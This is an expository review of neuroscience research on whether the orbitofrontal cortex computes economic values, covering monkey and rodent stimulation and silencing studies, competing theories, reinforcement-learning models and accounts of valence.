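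Other researchers have also found value-related signals in the OFC. Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019), in *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, showed monkeys two offers in turn and found many neurons that tracked the difference in value between them once the second appeared. But neurons in many other regions also represent the values of goods, as *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* notes, so the signals in the OFC may not be the ones that drive choice. Experimenters therefore turned to interventions.

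### Raising two values at once

In 2020, Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory published experiments in which researchers passed a current through an electrode in a monkey's OFC on some trials and compared its choices with those on the other trials. The current increased activity in the cells for both A and B, so the researchers couldn't raise the value of A alone. Instead, they relied on the fact that offer value cells adjust to the range of values.

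Suppose the cells for each juice fire between 0 and 20 times a second. In one session, the value of A varies from 0 to 12 and the value of B from 0 to 6. A current that adds two spikes a second raises the firing rate of both groups of cells by a tenth of its range. If later stages convert those spikes to value as they normally do, this adds 1.2 to the value of A but only 0.6 to the value of B, so the monkey should choose A more often. If the experimenter swaps the ranges, the same current should favour B.

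This pattern appeared at 50 microamps (µA, millionths of an amp). Across 96 sessions with both offers on the screen together, the current tended to favour the juice with the wider range of values, although the correlation was only about 0.34. The researchers also ran 33 pairs of back-to-back sessions in which they kept the juices and electrode position the same and changed only the ranges, and the bias generally shifted in the predicted direction. This is hard to explain if the current was just confusing the monkey or pushing it towards its favourite juice.

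In the other experiment, the monkeys saw the offers one after the other, and the researchers used currents of 25, 50 or, most often, 125 µA. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa, 2022) reports that the bias towards the juice with the wider range was weak at 25 µA, strongest at 50 µA and absent at 125 µA. Stimulation during one offer also tended to favour the other offer, and this effect grew with the current, possibly because the current adds less activity to cells already responding to the juice on the screen than to the quieter cells for the other juice.

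At 125 µA, the monkeys' choices became more variable when the current came during the second offer, but not when it came during the first. A monkey can't compare the offers until it has seen both, so the current might have disrupted the comparison. But Ballesta and colleagues thought a current this strong could also affect nearby nerve fibres that connect other regions. They couldn't tell whether the disruption occurred in the OFC, in some other area that compares values, or in the early planning of the eye movement.

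### Disrupting the comparison

They therefore tried currents of only 5 to 15 µA, which should affect little beyond the OFC. Two monkeys completed 91 sessions of about 400 trials each. The researchers stimulated during the first offer in 49 sessions and during the second in the other 42. In each session, they stimulated on a random half of the trials that offered a real choice.

Neither kind of stimulation systematically changed the relative value of the juices. Stimulation during the second offer made both monkeys' choices more variable, as in the last column of the table above, while stimulation during the first offer did not.

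Ballesta and colleagues considered whether a current might make choices more variable by adding noise to the value signals, disrupting their comparison, interfering with the eye movement or making the monkey lose interest. The monkeys had to value juice during both offers, so the researchers think that interference with valuation should also have appeared when they stimulated during the first offer. It should also have changed the relative value or biased choices towards the first or second offer, as the stronger currents did. The monkeys made no more errors and responded no more slowly under stimulation, which counts against a loss of interest. They also didn't start repeating their previous choice or favouring one side. The current is also unlikely to have disrupted planning of the eye movement, since neurons in the monkey OFC don't seem to represent the direction of a response.

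This is good evidence that the OFC contributes to more than valuation, but it doesn't fully isolate comparison. During the second offer, a monkey also has to remember the first. A current that degraded this memory might make choices more variable without favouring either juice, and it wouldn't do this while the first offer was still on the screen. The lack of bias shows that the average values didn't change much, but random noise can affect choices without changing the average.

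The effect of the current's strength is also puzzling, because choices became more variable at 5 to 15 µA and at 125 µA, but not at 25 or 50 µA. Ballesta and colleagues speculate that very weak currents mainly activate small inhibitory neurons, upsetting the balance required for the comparison, while moderate currents also activate the larger excitatory neurons and preserve the balance. The result doesn't depend on this explanation, but recording from both types of neuron during stimulation would make it easier to interpret.

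The timing is evidence against the theory that a person or animal chooses by shifting attention between two options and gathering evidence for whichever one they are attending to. If the monkeys had chosen this way, interference during either offer should have affected their choices. The results also challenge theories in which the decision is only a contest between plans for movement. But the researchers acknowledge that other regions, including those that plan movement, may also contribute to the comparison.

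### Choosing with the region switched off

Stimulation can show that activity in the OFC influences a choice, but not that choosing requires the OFC. To test whether it is necessary, researchers silence the OFC, mostly in rodents. They make its neurons sensitive to light, then use a laser to silence them while the animal decides.

Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2017), in *Lateral orbitofrontal inactivation dissociates devaluation-sensitive behavior and economic choice*, silenced the outer part of the OFC in rats. This didn't change the rats' choices, though it did disrupt another behaviour that depends on the current value of a food. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, silenced the inner part. Six rats chose between amounts of flavoured pellets, including banana, bacon and chocolate, by touching symbols on a screen.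 If the rats could no longer tell how much they liked each flavour, they should have become indifferent between equal numbers of pellets, but the silencing didn't affect their choices.

The rats were indifferent between the pellets at an average ratio of about 1.65 to 1, whether the laser was on or off. The experiment was sensitive enough to detect a change of about a tenth. The rats' choices also stayed just as consistent, and their preferences across different pairs of pellets remained transitive. The laser did affect the same rats in a task that required more and more responses for each reward, so the method was working.

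Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, got a very different result. Their mice smelled an odour from each side and licked one of two spouts. The type of odour indicated the drink and its strength indicated the amount. In one normal session, a mouse valued drink A about 2.2 times as much as drink B. When the researchers used light to silence the lateral orbital area, the rodent counterpart of the region that Padoa-Schioppa studies in monkeys, all seven mice chose less consistently. The relative value they placed on the drinks also rose in some sessions and fell in others. Three control mice without the light-sensitive protein needed for silencing received the same light and chose normally.

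The mice tended to fall back on simple routines, such as licking the same side again. Ballesta and colleagues suggest that silencing the region removed it from the decision altogether, so the mice had to choose in some other way. The weak current in monkeys only made the usual process noisier.

The difference between rats and mice doesn't fully explain the disagreement. In *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023) trained rats to choose between blackcurrant- and lemon-flavoured water. Silencing the OFC in 12 rats made them less likely to choose the larger drink and slowed their easy choices. On trials with silencing, their flavour preferences also no longer matched their usual ones.

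Gore and colleagues also studied the dorsomedial striatum, a deeper brain region that receives signals from the OFC and helps animals choose actions. Silencing this region, or only its input from the OFC, made the rats worse at choosing the larger drink but left their flavour preferences intact. Activity related to the choice appeared in the OFC about 24 milliseconds before it appeared in the striatum when the rats chose the larger drink, and about 45 milliseconds after when they chose the smaller one. These averages are imprecise, with standard errors of around 25 milliseconds, but together with the silencing results they suggest that the OFC passes information to the striatum before a good choice.

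A control task casts some doubt on the idea that the OFC stores values. Even with the OFC silenced, the rats responded faster to signals for larger drinks when they saw only one signal and had no choice to make. They could still use information about value, so their difficulty arose when they had to choose.

### Practice, method and species

Gore and colleagues suspected that heavy training had turned choices into habits in some earlier experiments. A rat that has faced the same pair of signals hundreds of times may remember which side to pick without comparing the two signals. Their own rats learned about each signal separately and saw pairs only during testing.

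Gardner, Sanchez and colleagues (2020) tested this explanation in *Processing in Lateral Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required to Estimate Subjective Preference*. First they gave rats familiar pairs of pellets in new amounts, such as three of one and six of the other. The rats' choices immediately fitted their established preferences, so the rats weren't relying on memorised answers to particular displays. Silencing the outer OFC had no detectable effect. Silencing the inner part may have had one, but it fell just short of statistical significance.

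Then they paired familiar pellets that the rats had never had to choose between. Normal rats took some time to settle on a stable preference, and rats with the outer OFC silenced took longer. If the rats had already had a fixed value for each pellet, they should have shown a stable preference straight away. This resembles the evidence that people construct some of their preferences when a question requires one. The rats seem to have built an ordering that included the new pair, and once it existed they could use it without the OFC.

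*Real-Time Value Integration during Economic Choice Is Regulated by Orbitofrontal Cortex* (Gardner, Conroy and colleagues, 2019) tested whether rats need the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) to adjust their choices when the value of a familiar food changes. Feeding the rats one type of pellet before a session normally changed their choices at once, in a direction that depended on which pellet they liked better. Silencing the OFC disrupted this adjustment, although the rats did not need the OFC to choose when the pellets' values had not changed.

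Practice could therefore reconcile most of the rat results. Gore and colleagues' rats were making new comparisons, for which the outer OFC seems to matter, while the rats in the first two experiments were making familiar ones. Whether practice explains the mouse results is less clear, because the mice chose between drinks such as water and sugar water over many sessions. Kuwabara and colleagues silenced the region by activating its inhibitory neurons, a method that often shuts an area down more completely. Partial silencing might leave enough activity for a well-practised choice but not for a new one. Zhou and colleagues, however, think some contrary results may come from artificially overactivating the OFC instead of inhibiting it.

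Rodents and monkeys also seem to represent their options differently. In rats and mice, many OFC neurons track the value of the option on the left or right, while in monkeys they track the value of a particular juice. Gore and colleagues suggest that this might be a true species difference, or that freely moving animals need a more detailed representation of space. Movement can't be the whole explanation, because Kuwabara and colleagues' mice had their heads fixed in place, as the monkeys did. Whatever the reason, a result about how rats choose between left and right may not apply to a monkey choosing between juices.

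### People with damage to the region

Padoa-Schioppa thinks people use the same circuit he studies in monkeys to choose dishes from a menu, investments or election candidates. He told WashU Medicine that "even major life decisions", such as choosing a career or a spouse, probably involve it. Experiments with two juices can't establish this, because choosing a spouse involves much more than deciding how much of one juice to accept in place of another.

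Researchers can't put electrodes into healthy people's brains, but they can study patients with injuries that affect the area. One such patient, EVR, could spend hours deciding where to eat. He compared seating plans and menus and drove to each restaurant to see how busy it was, but still couldn't choose. He also went bankrupt after investing all his savings with a man of questionable reputation, against the advice of family and friends. His intellectual abilities otherwise seemed intact.

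Group studies find less dramatic effects. *Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023) reviews studies of patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which includes the inner part of the OFC and some neighbouring areas. These patients' choices tend to vary more from one occasion to the next, but the effect is small and some studies don't find it. Their preferences are still mostly transitive, and they make decisions readily. Studies of their choices about risk and about waiting for larger rewards have conflicting results.

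The patients have more consistent difficulty when values change. They struggle when the reward moves from one option to another, and they may keep choosing signals for a food after eating their fill of it. Messimeris and colleagues conclude that the region probably influences choices without being essential to them, and that other areas may compensate for its loss. This resembles the results from practised rats, but the comparison is loose because the patients' injuries are mostly closer to the middle of the brain than the site of the monkey recordings, and because permanent damage gives the brain time to adapt, which a second or two of laser light doesn't.

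### A scale of value or a map of the task

The difficulty with changed values suggests a different account of what the OFC does. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (Barack, 2025) compares the theory that the OFC represents how much options are worth (the value theory) with the theory that it represents the structure of the situation (the task state theory). A task state is a situation together with whatever matters for what can happen next. For example, a pedestrian at the kerb is in one state. Crossing may lead to the far pavement or to hospital, each with some probability, and waiting leads back to the kerb. A map of these states and the transitions between them may include how good each state is, as one feature among several.

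In one study that supports the task state theory, people in a scanner saw a face and a house in the same picture and judged the age of one of them. If its age category had changed on the previous trial, they had to switch to judging the other. They had to keep track of information that wasn't in the current picture, and the researchers could identify these hidden states from activity in the OFC. Zhou and colleagues describe a similar result in rats that followed two alternating sequences of odours. Some positions in the two sequences had the same odour and the same reward, but OFC neurons still distinguished between them, whereas neurons that tracked only value should have responded the same way to both.

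The effects of brain damage in monkeys are also a problem for the value theory. Monkeys without a working OFC can still learn which objects lead to food, which seems to require some representation of value. But after eating their fill of a preferred food, many keep choosing the object that leads to it. According to the task state theory, they have kept their general preferences but can't update the map to show that they are full.

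Padoa-Schioppa responds by distinguishing value in choice from value in learning. Monkeys in the juice task already know what each colour means, so he thinks findings about learning have little bearing on his theory. This distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't explain the results of Gardner and colleagues, who copied the monkeys' choice task using well-trained rats and so studied the kind of value his theory is meant to explain. A value theorist would have to appeal to differences in species, anatomy or method instead.

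The task state theory has exceptions too. In one experiment, monkeys had to choose an image from one group four times in a row before switching to another group. Nothing on the screen indicated which strategy was currently correct, so they had to keep track of it. Monkeys with extensive OFC damage did this as well as healthy ones. Other regions, including the hippocampus, also represent task states. One compromise is that the OFC sets up or updates the values of states that other regions represent. Barack objects that some animals with OFC damage can still learn initial values, so the theory might need to separate setting values up from updating them.

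Barack uses this history to explain how neuroscientists decide which evidence matters. They start with a hypothesis about what a region computes, meaning which inputs it turns into which outputs, and then give more weight to behaviour that seems to require that computation. This describes the dispute well, but it also shows how easily either side could protect its theory from contrary results by dividing the computation again. A new distinction is more convincing if it also makes an untested prediction.

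Both theories can make such predictions. If the OFC mainly represents task structure, damaging it should affect behaviour even when values stay the same. Zhou and colleagues cite several examples, including a task in which rats normally learn about a new signal because the kind of reward changes, even though its worth doesn't. The value theory's best prediction was that a current would favour whichever juice had the wider range of values. A map that includes each offer's value could accommodate that result, but the idea of a map alone doesn't imply which juice the current should favour.

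## Could the brain choose without computing values?

The value theory and the task state theory disagree about the orbitofrontal cortex, but both allow that some neurons represent how much an option is worth. Hayden and Niv questioned this shared assumption in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021). Economists such as Friedman had claimed only that people choose as if they compared values. Neuroeconomists then looked for those values in the brain, and Hayden and Niv think the field treated their existence as an axiom when it was a hypothesis. Hayden and Niv accept that a brain can work out what something is worth when it needs to, but doubt that it usually chooses this way.

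Given a choice between an orange and a car, someone who is very thirsty takes the orange and someone who has to get across town takes the car. Neither needs to know what the orange or the car is worth. The brain could settle even close choices, which seem to call for more careful valuation, by picking at random or repeating an earlier choice. When people do deliberate, they may spend more time comparing brands of tuna than the savings are worth, which would be surprising if their brains already had time and money on one scale.

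### What would count as a value

Hayden and Niv use "value" for the worth of a single item or event, such as a bowl of soup. It has to be scalar, meaning that one number captures it, and cardinal, so that soup has its number whatever the other options are. The number also has to be in a common currency that covers cars and hours of rest as well as soup. A brain that registered only that soup is better than curry wouldn't have values in this sense.

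Sripada's 2026 reply to Hayden and Niv defines a common currency less strictly, as one continuous scale that represents either the size of values or the size of the differences between them. A brain that registered only "soup is better than curry by 1.5" could have a common currency by Sripada's definition but not by Hayden and Niv's, and some of their disagreement comes from this difference.

The idea that people compare options by such numbers goes back at least to 1738, when Daniel Bernoulli used it to explain a puzzle about gambling. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins $1 if that is the first toss, $2 if it is the second, $4 if it is the third, and so on. Each possibility adds 50 cents to the expected winnings, which are therefore infinite, yet people won't pay even $10 to play. Bernoulli suggested that each extra dollar is worth less to the player than the one before.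 Hayden and Niv object that if the worth of extra dollars fell fast enough to explain this puzzle, it wouldn't fit people's choices elsewhere. Rules of thumb that don't involve computing such a value fit people's behaviour in the game better.

### What else rises with value

A neuron that fires more for better options may not represent value, because better options also attract attention, make an animal more alert and speed up its movements. Stott and Redish (2015), in *Representations of Value in the Brain*, note that reward affects firing even in the primary visual cortex, an early stage of visual processing. One of their explanations is that many of these neurons serve another function, such as detecting a target, and value only strengthens or weakens their response.

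A neuron that seems to encode value may also just identify an option. Suppose some neurons respond to three juices at random, regardless of how much the monkey likes them. There are six possible orders of response, so about one neuron in six will happen to fire most for the best juice and least for the worst, and another sixth will do the reverse. About a third of these neurons would therefore appear to track value. Hayden and Niv point out that the OFC contains neurons of both kinds, though most of its neurons show no relationship to value.

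This explanation works less well for Padoa-Schioppa's experiments, which varied the amount of each juice as well as its type. It also doesn't easily explain an older finding that Barack cites, in which OFC neurons responded less to an odour once the animal had drunk its fill of the juice paired with it. The odour hadn't changed, so a neuron that only identified it should have responded as before. But a full animal presumably also pays less attention to the odour, so the finding doesn't rule out every alternative.

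The signals can also depend on what else is available. In 1999, Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz found OFC neurons that responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad later found cells whose responses did not change with the alternative, but Hayden and Niv judge that most findings show responses that do. The neurons might be adapting to the range of rewards, as offer value cells do, but Hayden and Niv think a simpler explanation is that the neurons signal which option the animal prefers. In that case the signal reflects a comparison that has already happened, and anyone who thinks the brain compares values still has to find the values that were compared.

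### No second measure of worth

Suppose researchers found neurons whose firing perfectly matched the worth they had inferred from an animal's choices, even as those choices changed. They still couldn't tell whether the neurons represented worth or only preference, the animal's tendency to choose one thing over another. To separate the two, they would need a case where preference changed but worth didn't, and they can infer worth only from preference. Hayden and Niv call this the neuroeconomic relativity problem, because there is no outside frame of reference for calibrating value.

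Tom Schonberg and colleagues changed which items people chose just by directing more attention to some of them. Activity in regions associated with value, including the OFC, changes after this kind of training. The training may change people's preferences without changing what the items are worth to them, in which case those regions follow preference rather than worth. But it may equally make the items worth more to people, and the choices are consistent with both descriptions.

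The problem limits what researchers can show about value, but it isn't evidence that brains don't compute it, since researchers also infer preferences and habits from behaviour. The problem resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's difficulty in separating what a person wants from how the person pursues it. Researchers can address it in a similar way, by assuming in advance some property that real values would have and preferences need not have.

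### Learning what to do without learning what it is worth

On Hayden and Niv's alternative, the brain learns a policy directly. It adjusts how likely it is to take each action in a situation without storing what the action is worth. In many such algorithms, learning depends on a reward prediction error, the difference between how well things have gone and how well the learner expected them to go:

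δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward the learner has just received, V(s) is the total future reward it expected in its previous situation, and V(s′) is the total it expects now. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If Ruth expects a lunch worth 5, gets one worth 7, and expects no further reward, the error is +2. If she hears on her way to the stall that a better cook is working today, her expectation rises from 5 to 7 before she receives any reward. With γ close to 1, the error is again about +2. Many dopamine neurons in the midbrain signal these errors by firing more when things turn out better than expected and less when they turn out worse.

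An actor-critic algorithm has two parts. The critic learns V(s) for each situation and uses it to calculate the error. The actor stores a weight for each action that determines how often the learner takes that action. A positive error raises the weight of the action that led to it, and a negative error lowers that weight.

Hayden and Niv imagine four actions that produce 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A learner that begins by choosing at random gets 2.25 drops on average. Once the critic has learned this average, the first action produces an error of −1.25, the second −0.25, and the third and fourth +0.75. The learner therefore chooses the last two more often, and the critic's estimate rises towards 3. Those two actions are equally good, but the algorithm eventually settles on one of them. The weights on the four actions might pass through 0, 0.1, 0.95 and 0.2 on the way to 0, 0, 1 and 0.

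Nobody could tell from the final weights that the second action produced twice as much juice as the first, or that the fourth was as good as the third. The critic doesn't contain this information either, because it has learned only that the situation as a whole is worth 3 drops. If the third spout ran dry, an animal that had stored the value of each action could switch straight to the fourth, but an actor-critic learner would have to rediscover the fourth by trial and error. A dopamine signal that fits the formula therefore doesn't by itself show that the brain values each option, since the formula requires only the value of the situation.

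Some dopamine signals may not depend on reward. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025), Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues trained mice to respond to different sounds with different movements. They found that dopamine activity in the tail of the striatum signalled an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly it was already inclined to take it. If Ruth takes soup 73% of the time, the error when she takes it again is 1 − 0.73, or 0.27. Learning from this error makes her more likely to take soup again, by the same amount whether the soup was good or bad. An animal that learned only this way could never find out which action brings rewards. Greenstreet and colleagues concluded that the signal works together with reward prediction errors, making associations stable once an animal has begun to repeat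 them.

### Choosing the lesser punishment

Hayden and Niv cite two experiments in which people seemed to learn policies. In both, participants chose between two options and then saw the results of both. Jian Li and Nathaniel Daw found in 2011 that as participants became more inclined towards one option, they became less inclined towards the other. Signals in the striatum followed the same pattern. A policy has to work like this because the probabilities of choosing each option add up to one, whereas someone learning two separate values would update each from its own results.

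In 2015, Stefano Palminteri and colleagues had people learn which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of two others brought punishments less often. They then offered new pairs, including the worse rewarding option against the better punishing one. Participants tended to choose the punishing option, although it was worth less on average. For example, if the rewarding option won £1 a quarter of the time and the punishing option lost £1 a quarter of the time, they would be worth 25p and minus 25p on average. Hayden and Niv explain that the punishing option had been the better one in its original pair, so people had learned to choose it, while they had learned to avoid the other.

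The result is evidence against a learner that stores the average worth of each option, but a learner could instead store how each option compares with the average for its pair. If the other two options win or lose £1 three-quarters of the time, the rewarding pair averages 50p and the punishing pair minus 50p. The first option is then 25p below its pair's average and the second is 25p above, so this learner would make the same mistake while still calculating amounts. The title of Palminteri and colleagues' paper, *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning*, is closer to this reading. Hayden and Niv acknowledge that broadly similar models can explain some other effects of context on choice.

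### A currency for learning

Sripada doesn't dispute that an actor can choose without consulting values. But an actor has to learn its weights from different kinds of reward, such as food and safety. A meal and an escape from danger can adjust the same weights only if they produce errors in the same units. Sripada concludes that algorithms that researchers call value-free still use a common currency while they learn. He adds that the finished policy contains information about value, because it identifies the actions that bring the most reward.

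The last point doesn't help Sripada much, because his own definition requires representing how much better an action is, not just identifying the best one. The point about learning is stronger, and Hayden and Niv had partly granted it by saying that reinforcement learning models presuppose a common scale for reward. But the models have that scale because their designers supply reward as a single number. The two sides disagree partly about whether a brain adds food and safety together, so evidence that it learns by something like these algorithms gives Sripada's view only partial support.

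An intervention could distinguish the two kinds of currency. Suppose an experimenter could briefly raise the value of soup in Ruth's brain. If she compares values when she chooses, she should be more likely to order soup today. If values only train her policy, she should order as usual today and gradually order soup more often over the following lunches.

### Deciding how to decide

A common currency is appealing partly because it is economical. Twenty kinds of goods make 190 pairs, so a brain that stored an exchange rate for each pair would have far more to learn, and far more to revise when one of the goods changed, than a brain that stored 20 values. Sripada calls this kind of argument the "How else?" argument.

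Hayden and Niv answer that people can choose in other ways. For example, someone looking for a flat can compare rents, take the cheapest flat if it is clearly cheaper than the others, and compare sizes only if it isn't. This method is roughly the priority heuristic, which never combines rent and size into one score. In laboratory studies where people decide what information to look at, they prefer to compare the options one attribute at a time rather than learn everything about one option before turning to the next.

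Sripada concedes that people who use such a rule don't choose between the options directly by value. But they also have to select a rule, and they often select a suitable one. People tend to look at only a few attributes when one or two are enough to find the best option, and to weigh more when many matter. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths explain this with a model in which people learn the value of each strategy for each kind of problem, where accuracy raises a strategy's value and time spent lowers it. Their experiments supported this model over three others with simpler ways of selecting a strategy.

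Sripada uses the same idea for conflicts between systems in the brain. One system might rate option A at 12 and option B at 4, while another has learned a policy that selects B. Their outputs have no common unit, but on his account the brain doesn't need one, because it can estimate which system is better to follow from how accurate, quick and effortful each has been. Wouter Kool and colleagues found that higher stakes lead people to rely more on planning, but only when planning improves accuracy. This fits the idea that people weigh the benefits of planning against its drawbacks better than it fits a fixed rule of planning whenever the stakes are high.

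This is one possible answer to Stott and Redish's question about what happens when several value signals conflict. But as a defence of the common currency it concedes a lot, because the values now belong to strategies, and a neuroscientist may find no signal for how much soup is worth to Ruth. A person could even learn a policy for choosing strategies, as an actor learns one for choosing actions. Sripada acknowledges that the evidence about strategies isn't decisive.

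### Lunches that win on most counts

Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, argue that there is no universal scale of value. They describe a university choosing between two job candidates, one with an h-index of 62 and a teaching score of 4 out of 10, the other with an h-index of 40 and a teaching score of 7. The h-index is a measure based on how often other researchers cite someone's work. The university can rank the candidates as researchers or as teachers, but Walasek and Brown deny that there is any general academic quality on which 22 points of h-index could outweigh 3 points of teaching. They admit that it is difficult to prove that no common scale exists, but argue that people's inconsistent choices are less puzzling without one.

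Suppose Ruth ranks three lunches separately on taste, price and health. When she is offered any two of them, she picks the one that ranks higher on more of these criteria.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | Soup | Curry | Pasty |
| Price | Curry | Pasty | Soup |
| Health | Pasty | Soup | Curry |

She picks soup over curry because it is tastier and healthier, curry over the pasty because it is tastier and cheaper, and the pasty over soup because it is cheaper and healthier. Her choices form a cycle even though none of the three rankings changes. Kenneth Arrow's general theorem about combining rankings is usually applied to voters, but Walasek and Brown apply it to the different considerations within one person. They conclude that someone who has only rankings to combine will inevitably be inconsistent.

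Sripada replies that inconsistent choices refute only the economists' version of value, which summarises consistent preferences. A brain that computes values over time, while its attention shifts, can also choose inconsistently. He illustrates this with multi-attribute decision field theory, a model in which attention moves at random between attributes. While attention is on one attribute, each option gains or loses support according to how it compares with the others on that attribute, and the model chooses the first option to build up enough of an advantage. Suppose candidates A and B are equally popular, A for personality and B for work ethic, and then a third candidate applies who closely resembles A. B gains support when attention is on work ethic. A and the newcomer both gain when it is on personality, so they split the resulting choices. B keeps about half the choices while A drops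 to about a quarter, which is roughly what people do. Under the logit rule, the newcomer would have taken choices from both A and B.

So a model with a common scale can produce these effects. But its scale probably wouldn't satisfy Hayden and Niv, because the total it gives an option depends on the other options and doesn't exist until the comparison begins.

### A network trained by policy learning

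A brain that learns a policy directly may still compute values. Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026), in *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, used an actor-critic method to train simulated networks of 256 neurons on several choice tasks. The method adjusts the policy directly, using the discounted reward that followed an action minus the critic's estimate, a quantity closely related to the reward prediction error. Their inputs included the amounts and probabilities on offer, but the networks had to learn from reward how much each good was worth. All 20 networks developed neurons like the three groups of cells that Padoa-Schioppa had found in monkeys, including some that tracked the value of a single offer.

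When Battista and colleagues removed the connections among a network's neurons, the network could no longer choose, but its neurons still carried information about value from the inputs. The researchers also trained 50 networks, varying the worth of one good from network to network. The strength of the input connections for that good closely matched the worth implied by each network's choices (R² = 0.84). In another experiment, networks trained only on offers in which amount and probability never varied together could still choose well when both varied.

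This last result suggests why these networks differed so much from Hayden and Niv's learner with four actions. A learner that faces the same four spouts every day can memorise which one to use, but a network choosing between offers it hasn't encountered before, such as seven drops at 40% and three drops at 90%, needs some way to combine amount and probability. The simulation doesn't establish that brains do the same, because its design may have encouraged value signals. Reward arrived as a single number, the critic and the actor drew on the same neurons, and training pushed the critic's output towards the total reward. A network with only an actor might have developed fewer value signals.

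### Juice and information on one scale

If real brains combine everything relevant to a choice into one value, some region should represent that value. *The utility of goods or actions?* (Petracca, 2022) describes evidence that the OFC tracks the size of a reward, the lateral prefrontal cortex tracks its probability, and the anterior cingulate cortex, another frontal region, tracks its size, probability and costs together.

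*A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards* (Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports strong evidence of a signal combining information and reward in the lateral habenula, a small, evolutionarily ancient structure that influences dopamine neurons. The researchers offered monkeys gambles for juice, some of which came with early information about how much they would get. The monkeys gave up juice for this information, even though they couldn't use it to get more. One monkey gave up 0.048 ml on average, or 16% of the expected juice from a typical offer. People who played a similar game for coins gave up about the same share.

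Most habenula neurons that responded strongly to an offer's features tracked the combined value of its juice and information, firing less for better offers. Many neurons in the pallidum, which sends signals to the habenula, tracked only juice or only information, or combined the two only partly. When a habenula neuron responded to an offer as if it were better than usual, the monkey was more likely to choose that offer.

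Bromberg-Martin and colleagues then passed a weak current through the habenula during one of the two offers. When the current came during the second offer, both monkeys became less likely to choose that offer, as if it contained 0.164 ml less juice for one monkey and 0.036 ml less for the other. Current during the first offer had no detectable effect. The monkeys' choices changed on the same trial as the current, so gradual training of a policy can't explain the effect. This is better evidence that the brain uses a currency at the time of choice than any finding about learning algorithms.

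There are still reasons to doubt this interpretation. The current may have activated nerve fibres passing through the habenula as well as its own neurons. The neurons' responses to offers also resembled reward prediction errors, so they may signal how an offer compares with what the monkey expected rather than the offer's value. The researchers estimated value from the monkeys' choices, so the relativity problem remains. An earlier study of part of the prefrontal cortex also found that most neurons there encoded information and juice separately. But the habenula results are hard to reconcile with the view that brains never value different goods on a common scale, which is a stronger claim than Hayden and Niv make.

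### Do two small offers add up to a large one?

Hayden and Niv propose a test to distinguish value signals from many other signals that resemble them. It builds on a 2016 experiment by Erin Rich and Joni Wallis, who trained a computer program to tell from OFC activity which of four amounts of juice a monkey was considering: 0.05, 0.10, 0.18 or 0.30 ml. The program did better than chance, but it might only have been distinguishing four kinds of outcome, as it could have done with four flavours. Hayden and Niv suggest showing a monkey two 0.05 ml offers together, a combination it has never seen. If the neurons represent value, their activity should resemble the response to a single 0.10 ml offer, but there is no reason to expect this if they represent the identity of outcomes.

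The test doesn't assume that twice as much juice is worth twice as much to the monkey. Two offers of 0.05 ml contain the same amount of juice as one of 0.10 ml, so they should be worth the same even if the second 0.05 ml adds less value than the first. But a neuron that tracked only the volume of juice would also pass. Hayden and Niv would find a positive result more convincing if the response also stayed the same after experimenters changed the monkey's preference in a way that shouldn't affect value, such as repeated exposure to an option.

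As of 2021, Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had run this test, and Sripada's reply doesn't discuss it. Battista and colleagues trained networks that chose between bundles of two goods as if they had added up the goods' values, but this result is about the choices of a simulation. In 2019, Alexandre Pastor-Bernier, Arkadiusz Stasiak and Wolfram Schultz came closer to the test in real brains by offering monkeys bundles of two juices. Some OFC neurons responded alike to bundles with different contents when the monkeys liked the bundles equally. Neither the identity of the juices nor their total volume easily explains that. But the monkeys had chosen between such bundles many times before, and a neuron that followed preference alone would have responded in the same way.

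## How could neural signals give rise to values such as honesty or friendship?

A monkey that gives up juice for early information is trading things it will get within seconds. Honesty is harder to connect to a brain, because Ruth has no sense organ for it and a lie can sound exactly like the truth. An account of how neurons give rise to valuing honesty has to explain how her brain comes to represent something so abstract and how that representation affects what she does. It should also explain why honesty can matter to her when she gains nothing from it.

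### Valence and prediction error

Worley's best guess in *Values, Valence, and Alignment* was that values are valence, and he credited the philosopher Peter Carruthers with laying out much of the case. In *On Valence*, Carruthers describes valence as the good or bad aspect of desires, emotions and moods, and as a plausible common currency for intuitive decisions in people and other animals. One theory he compares is that valence is a command about an experience, such as "more of this!" The other, which he prefers, is that valence represents how good or bad something is for the creature. Unlike a command, a representation can be wrong, so if Carruthers is right, Ruth's brain made an error when the stall's bad lunch appealed to her.

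Researchers don't agree on what valence is. In an informal survey of 175 people, recruited mainly through emotion journals, scientific societies and a philosophy mailing list, respondents disagreed even about its basic structure.

Worley also proposed a source for valence, drawing on predictive coding, the theory that the brain predicts its own inputs and works to reduce the mismatch. He described the brain as a hierarchy of control systems, each a little like a thermostat, with a set point that experience may be unable to change. A control system sends a positive signal when its input is close to the prediction, a negative signal when it is far off, and a neutral one when it has too little information. As these signals pass up the hierarchy, people experience them as good, bad or neutral. If a lunch turns out better than Ruth expected, dopamine neurons signal a positive reward prediction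 error, but in Worley's theory the mismatch is bad.

The theory predicts some recognisable experiences. Familiar things should feel good, and losing them should feel bad. People whose behaviour is hard to predict should seem creepy. Mixed feelings should occur when different control systems send opposite signals at the same time. Worley compared the evidence for the theory to that for evolutionary psychology, where it is easy to invent a story that fits what one already knows.

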